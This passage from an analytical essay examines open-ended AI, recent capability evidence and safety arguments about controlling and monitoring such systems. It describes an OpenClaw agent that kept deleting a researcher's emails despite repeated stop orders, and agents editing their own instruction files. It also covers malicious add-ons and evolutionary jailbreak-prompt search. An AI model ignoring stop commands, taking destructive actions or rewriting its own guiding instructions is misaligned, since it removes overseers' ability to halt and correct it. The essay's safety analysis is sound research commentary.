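The most striking recent discoveries came from systems that worked on problems set by people. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

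This could be an example of open-ended search. No training set contained the answer, so the agents had to generate ideas and test them, much as Hughes and colleagues had proposed. If later attempts built on earlier ones in ways that an observer could learn to follow, the run may have been open-ended for 88 hours.

One can also see it as a superhuman result achieved without open-endedness. People chose the problem and the standard of proof, and the search had a definite end. *From AGI to ASI* offers some support for this view by classing automated theorem proving as mostly combination and exploration within spaces that people defined. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) makes the related argument that any loop with an exact test can improve without human data but does not change its test. It also conjectures that a research system made up only of machines would keep solving problems while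 its supply of new ones ran out.

The second reading fits the published facts better, since a single proof is not a continuing series of artifacts. Researchers would need to examine the agents' intermediate work to establish the first reading. The run is also weaker evidence of machine invention if the central idea came from people, and the origin of the method is disputed. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

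The result shows that AI with a fixed goal and a reliable verifier can get further on a famous problem than people had. On either reading, it leaves open whether ASI must be open-ended, because a system can excel at mathematics without being superhuman across a wide range of tasks.

### Whether passive data has reached its limit

Hughes and colleagues forecast a plateau only for scaling on passive data. AI as a whole has not plateaued. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of about 145 on its capability index in March 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro about 159 a year later. Epoch labels both as reasoning models, which typically receive extensive reinforcement learning after their initial training on text. The rise in scores is therefore weak evidence about whether scaling on passive data alone leads to a plateau.

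Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data, is closer to what the forecast was about. OpenAI reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) how well its models predict unseen text after this stage, using OpenAI's own code as the test. The evaluator METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

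The acceleration counts against a general plateau in pretraining. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, so greater scale alone probably does not explain it. Better algorithms or data written by other models could also have contributed. The loss figures do not show how much of the gain came from passively collected data, so the narrower forecast remains untested.

Developers no longer rely on passive data alone. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. This fits the 2024 paper's claim that AI needs to learn from experience. It is weaker evidence that AI needs to be open-ended, because an agent can learn a lot from a fixed set of tasks and then have nothing new to find.

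### The fastest path

Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with seven others, has since co-founded Recursive, a company that has raised $650 million and calls open-ended self-improvement the "fastest path" to superintelligence. This is a weaker claim than "essential", since a fastest path can have slower alternatives. But the 2024 paper already used the phrase "fastest path", so Recursive's wording is not a retreat from the paper's position.

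Open-endedness is the fastest path to superhuman AI only if it gets there sooner than other approaches would with the same money and computing power. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's results are only a little evidence on this, because the experiment compared two ways of running an evolutionary search and tested neither against spending the same resources on a larger model or more conventional training.

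## Whether pursuing open-endedness makes AI more dangerous

In the safety section of their 2024 paper, Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness brings risks beyond those of foundation models. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, because solutions to these risks may depend on how a system is designed. They discuss five areas of risk: what the AI creates and does, whether people understand it, whether people can guide it, how society adapts, and what emerges from all of these together.

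An open-ended system could invent things with harmful uses as well as good ones, and the danger grows if it acts on its inventions immediately. It might pursue a goal it picked up by accident in training, or follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose. People cannot supervise such a system properly unless they understand at least part of what it makes. Guiding it is also hard, because many open-ended systems have no clear objective for a designer to adjust. Without guidance, a system might keep producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

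Society would also have to adapt to inventions that are surprising by definition. Hughes and colleagues want safeguards against runaway feedback like that in stock-market flash crashes, and they want governments to be able to change the rules before harmful inventions become entrenched. People and AI systems that are each safe alone may also cause trouble in combination. Two open-ended systems might even interact in a way that stops both from being open-ended, which would halt progress and leave society unable to respond to new problems.

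Hughes and colleagues call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" for an open-ended system worth building, and say people should not try to build a powerful one without them. They point to existing research that might help, such as safe exploration, which keeps a learning agent away from harmful actions. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

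"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" also argues that safety itself needs open-endedness, because some dangers of ASI will be impossible to foresee. On this view, people and AI together must keep finding new solutions, much as societies developed norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. This supports having open-ended discovery somewhere, but not necessarily in the AI, since human science already provides some. The comparison with society also depends on how quickly new hazards appear. Norms developed over generations, and a system that invented new hazards every week might not leave enough time to find remedies.

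### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, who were trying to build open-ended AI themselves, had analysed these risks earlier. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), they asked whether anyone could constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. Clune and Lehman had helped create POET, the system that evolves obstacle courses.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what a designer wants (the ideal objective), what the search rewards (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents come to pursue (the agent incentives). In ordinary machine learning, the reward usually matches what the designer wants directly, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is often only a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer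 to someone who regulates an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which they analyse as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human beings, who developed aims of their own. For example, people use birth control to satisfy a desire that evolved because it led to children. Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what people value, including love and justice, depends on this freedom from evolution's incentives. Most safety research tries to prevent this kind of divergence between an AI's goals and the goals its designers set, so it is in tension with the hope that agents will outgrow their incentives.

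Evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can control open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what such a process has made. But the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did nothing to solve the problem they were brought in for.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed experiments to measure control directly. One would copy a search partway through and let the copies continue with different random choices, to see how far they diverge. Another would require a search to find good solutions in certain categories without finding any in a forbidden category. They made few confident recommendations, because the existing evidence did not show whether the tension between creativity and control could be resolved.

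### The argument from novelty

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues developed these concerns into a detailed case for caution in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, first posted in February 2025. They published a revised version at ICML 2026 as *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They adopt the 2024 definition of open-endedness and identify seven kinds of risk.

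Three of the risks of open-endedness concern control: the system's future artifacts are unpredictable, creative freedom conflicts with control, and the system's goals may depart from human values. This departure can happen as the system changes, which makes earlier safety tests out of date. It can also happen when competition pushes individually harmless agents to harm others.

Two more risks are practical. Results are hard to reproduce or trace to a cause because the effects of small early changes compound and mix with later random events. Long searches also use a lot of computing power and human attention, and may not produce anything useful. The remaining two risks are a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, and a group of social harms. These harms include innovation faster than people can absorb, unclear legal responsibility, and human values that gradually shift to fit what the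 AI produces.

Sheth and colleagues define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks. They reject definitions based on errors, because nobody can list in advance the possible errors of a system that keeps doing new things.

The formal argument starts from the novelty condition, under which an observer who has stopped learning will always meet a less predictable artifact later. A safety judgement made now may therefore fail for later artifacts. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory accepts a risk of serious harm of at most 0.05 from any artifact. Its assessors estimate a risk of 0.01 for the next artifact and approve the system, but this approval does not protect against a later artifact with a risk of 0.20.

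The warning is sound, but the novelty condition does not imply that the risk will rise. The condition concerns prediction error, and an artifact can be harder to predict without being more harmful. For example, AlphaGo's strategies surprised experts but did not endanger anyone. The condition does imply that assessors' knowledge will go out of date if they stop learning. Whether the danger grows depends on what the system makes and what it can do.

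Sheth and colleagues also attribute unpredictability to the lack of an explicit objective. When an agent learns from a known reward, people can at least expect it to do things that earn the reward. But the 2024 definition allows a system to have an objective, and one of its main examples is AlphaGo, which trained to win at Go. So this part of the argument applies to systems that search for novelty or diversity, not to every open-ended system.

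### An overseer who keeps learning

A real overseer would keep learning, and the learnability condition guarantees that seeing more artifacts helps it predict. An extension of the earlier coin-toss example, which comes from neither paper, shows how much unpredictability can remain. Each toss either adds a stake to a running total or subtracts it. The overseer has seen every toss so far and predicts the total after the next one. The table gives the expected squared error of that prediction.

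| Stake on toss number n | Error for toss 10 | Error for toss 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

All three processes satisfy both conditions of the 2024 definition. But for an overseer who keeps up, prediction error stays constant in one, grows without limit in another and almost disappears in the third. So an attentive overseer can't tell how surprising the next artifact will be just from knowing that a system is open-ended.

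Keeping up with the system may be the hard part of overseeing it. With a constant stake of 1, an overseer who is 100 tosses behind has an expected error of 101, compared with 1 for an overseer who is up to date. If a system produces artifacts faster than people can study them, its overseers become like the observer who has stopped learning, and the argument from novelty applies again.

This weakens the claim that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable but supports Sheth and colleagues' recommendation of continuous evaluation rather than a single approval. They suggest that a monitor that uses few resources could check every artifact and pass doubtful ones to reviewers that use more. They also propose a complexity budget, which would limit artifacts to what people can evaluate.

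### Why prediction is not control

Even an overseer who predicts an artifact accurately may be unable to prevent harm. Predicting the recipe for a dangerous virus, for example, doesn't make the recipe safer. The overseer may also be predicting the wrong thing. Someone who forecasts only how well new drugs treat a disease could be right every time and still miss a lethal side effect. And because both conditions use expected loss, the average can be good even when the overseer fails to predict a rare disaster.

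Control also requires the ability to intervene, which does not always depend on prediction. A sealed simulation limits the damage a system can do even if nobody can predict what it will invent. Sheth and colleagues recommend such simulations when real actions could have catastrophic consequences that are hard to anticipate. The protection ends when people use the results outside the simulation. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term risks to come from this step, as agents trained in simulation met conditions it had left out.

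### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues call the trade-off between safety, speed and novelty an "Impossible Triangle" and state that an open-ended system cannot achieve all three at once. They support this with examples rather than a proof: drug discovery needs slow, careful validation, games and art can accept more risk for the sake of novelty, and self-driving vehicles need quick, reliable responses more than new ideas. These examples show that priorities differ between applications, but not that a system could never achieve all three. Elsewhere, Sheth and colleagues make the weaker claim that improving two of the three *often* compromises the other.

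The weaker claim is plausible wherever people have to check the results. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can check 40 artifacts that take an hour each, but only 10 if they are so unfamiliar that each takes four hours. If the system produces more than that, some will go unchecked.

But this limit depends on how much work checking takes, which can decrease. A program can quickly produce new mathematical proofs while a formal checker rejects every invalid one. If the program can only submit proofs, it poses little direct danger. Sheth and colleagues themselves say that fixed rules can close off part of a search and leave the rest open-ended, so a system can gain some safety without giving up open-endedness.

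### The OpenClaw incidents

The 2026 version of the paper illustrates its concerns with incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can manage a person's email, calendar and files. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in December 2025 under the name Clawdbot.

The best-known incident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, whose account Willison (2026) reproduced. Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses a long history to fit the model's limited context, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. A screenshot shows Yue ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands to delete old mail. Yue could not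 stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The researcher Kate Crawford, quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026), said it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

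None of these accounts describes an open-ended system. The agent had an ordinary task and failed because it lost an instruction. In their 2025 version, Sheth and colleagues class even autonomous, continually adapting agents as "traditional" unless they meet the definition of open-endedness. The incident is better evidence of the difference between prediction and control, since Yue could see what the agent was doing but could not stop it remotely.

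Sheth and colleagues also attribute 512 security vulnerabilities to ClawHub, a public catalogue of add-on skills for OpenClaw. According to their source, Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* (2026), an audit in late January found these vulnerabilities in OpenClaw itself and rated eight as critical. Kaspersky separately reports that attackers published more than 230 malicious add-ons on ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a week. Both problems are serious, but they could affect any popular agent with broad access to people's computers.

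Another example from Sheth and colleagues comes closer to open-endedness. They cite a vendor's account of drift in SOUL.md, one of the text files in which OpenClaw stores the instructions that shape an agent's behaviour. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that an agent can edit these files and that OpenClaw inserts SOUL.md into the agent's context when the agent wakes. An agent could therefore alter its own future behaviour, although this does not confirm the vendor's account. Drift alone would not make the agent open-ended, because its successive versions would also have to be novel and learnable.

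### Objections to the case for caution

Sheth and colleagues discuss the objection that too much caution would hold back innovation. According to this objection, current open-ended systems are too weak to cause great harm, so safety work can wait until the dangers are concrete. Sheth and colleagues concede that putting safety first might slow progress, but they want developers to build it in from the beginning. Hughes and colleagues' point about design strengthens this reply, because a developer who leaves safety until later may have to rebuild the system. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly recommended studying control in low-stakes systems before the problem became critical.

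The case for caution also does not require research on open-endedness to stop. The 2026 paper's title calls for safety before deployment. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from co-author Sahar Abdelnabi's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, describes the paper's message as a call for safety research to advance alongside capabilities.

Sheth and colleagues argue that rules can prevent some failures in open-ended systems even if they cannot cover every unsafe behaviour. Others might object that safety measures are futile because these systems cannot be controlled. If so, that would be a strong reason not to deploy a powerful one at all.

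A more favourable view is that open-ended methods can make AI safer by finding flaws in models. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan and colleagues, including Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel, who also co-wrote the open-endedness paper, used an evolutionary search to generate varied prompts that make language models misbehave. Developers can then train a model to resist such prompts. Sheth and colleagues welcome this use and suggest that one open-ended AI could also evolve alongside another and judge its artifacts, or search ahead for harmful ones so that people could intervene before the main system reached them. They caution that testing a fixed model is not enough for an open-ended system, and that testers would have to probe the whole process as it changes.

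Searching ahead is itself dangerous, since a system that looks for new pathogens in order to forbid them must first design them. Open-ended search can also miss important flaws. Hughes and colleagues note that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a system explores every part of a problem. Their example is a set of strategies that beat Go programs modelled on AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Self-play had produced superhuman players without removing this weakness, and only a search designed to find weaknesses exposed it.
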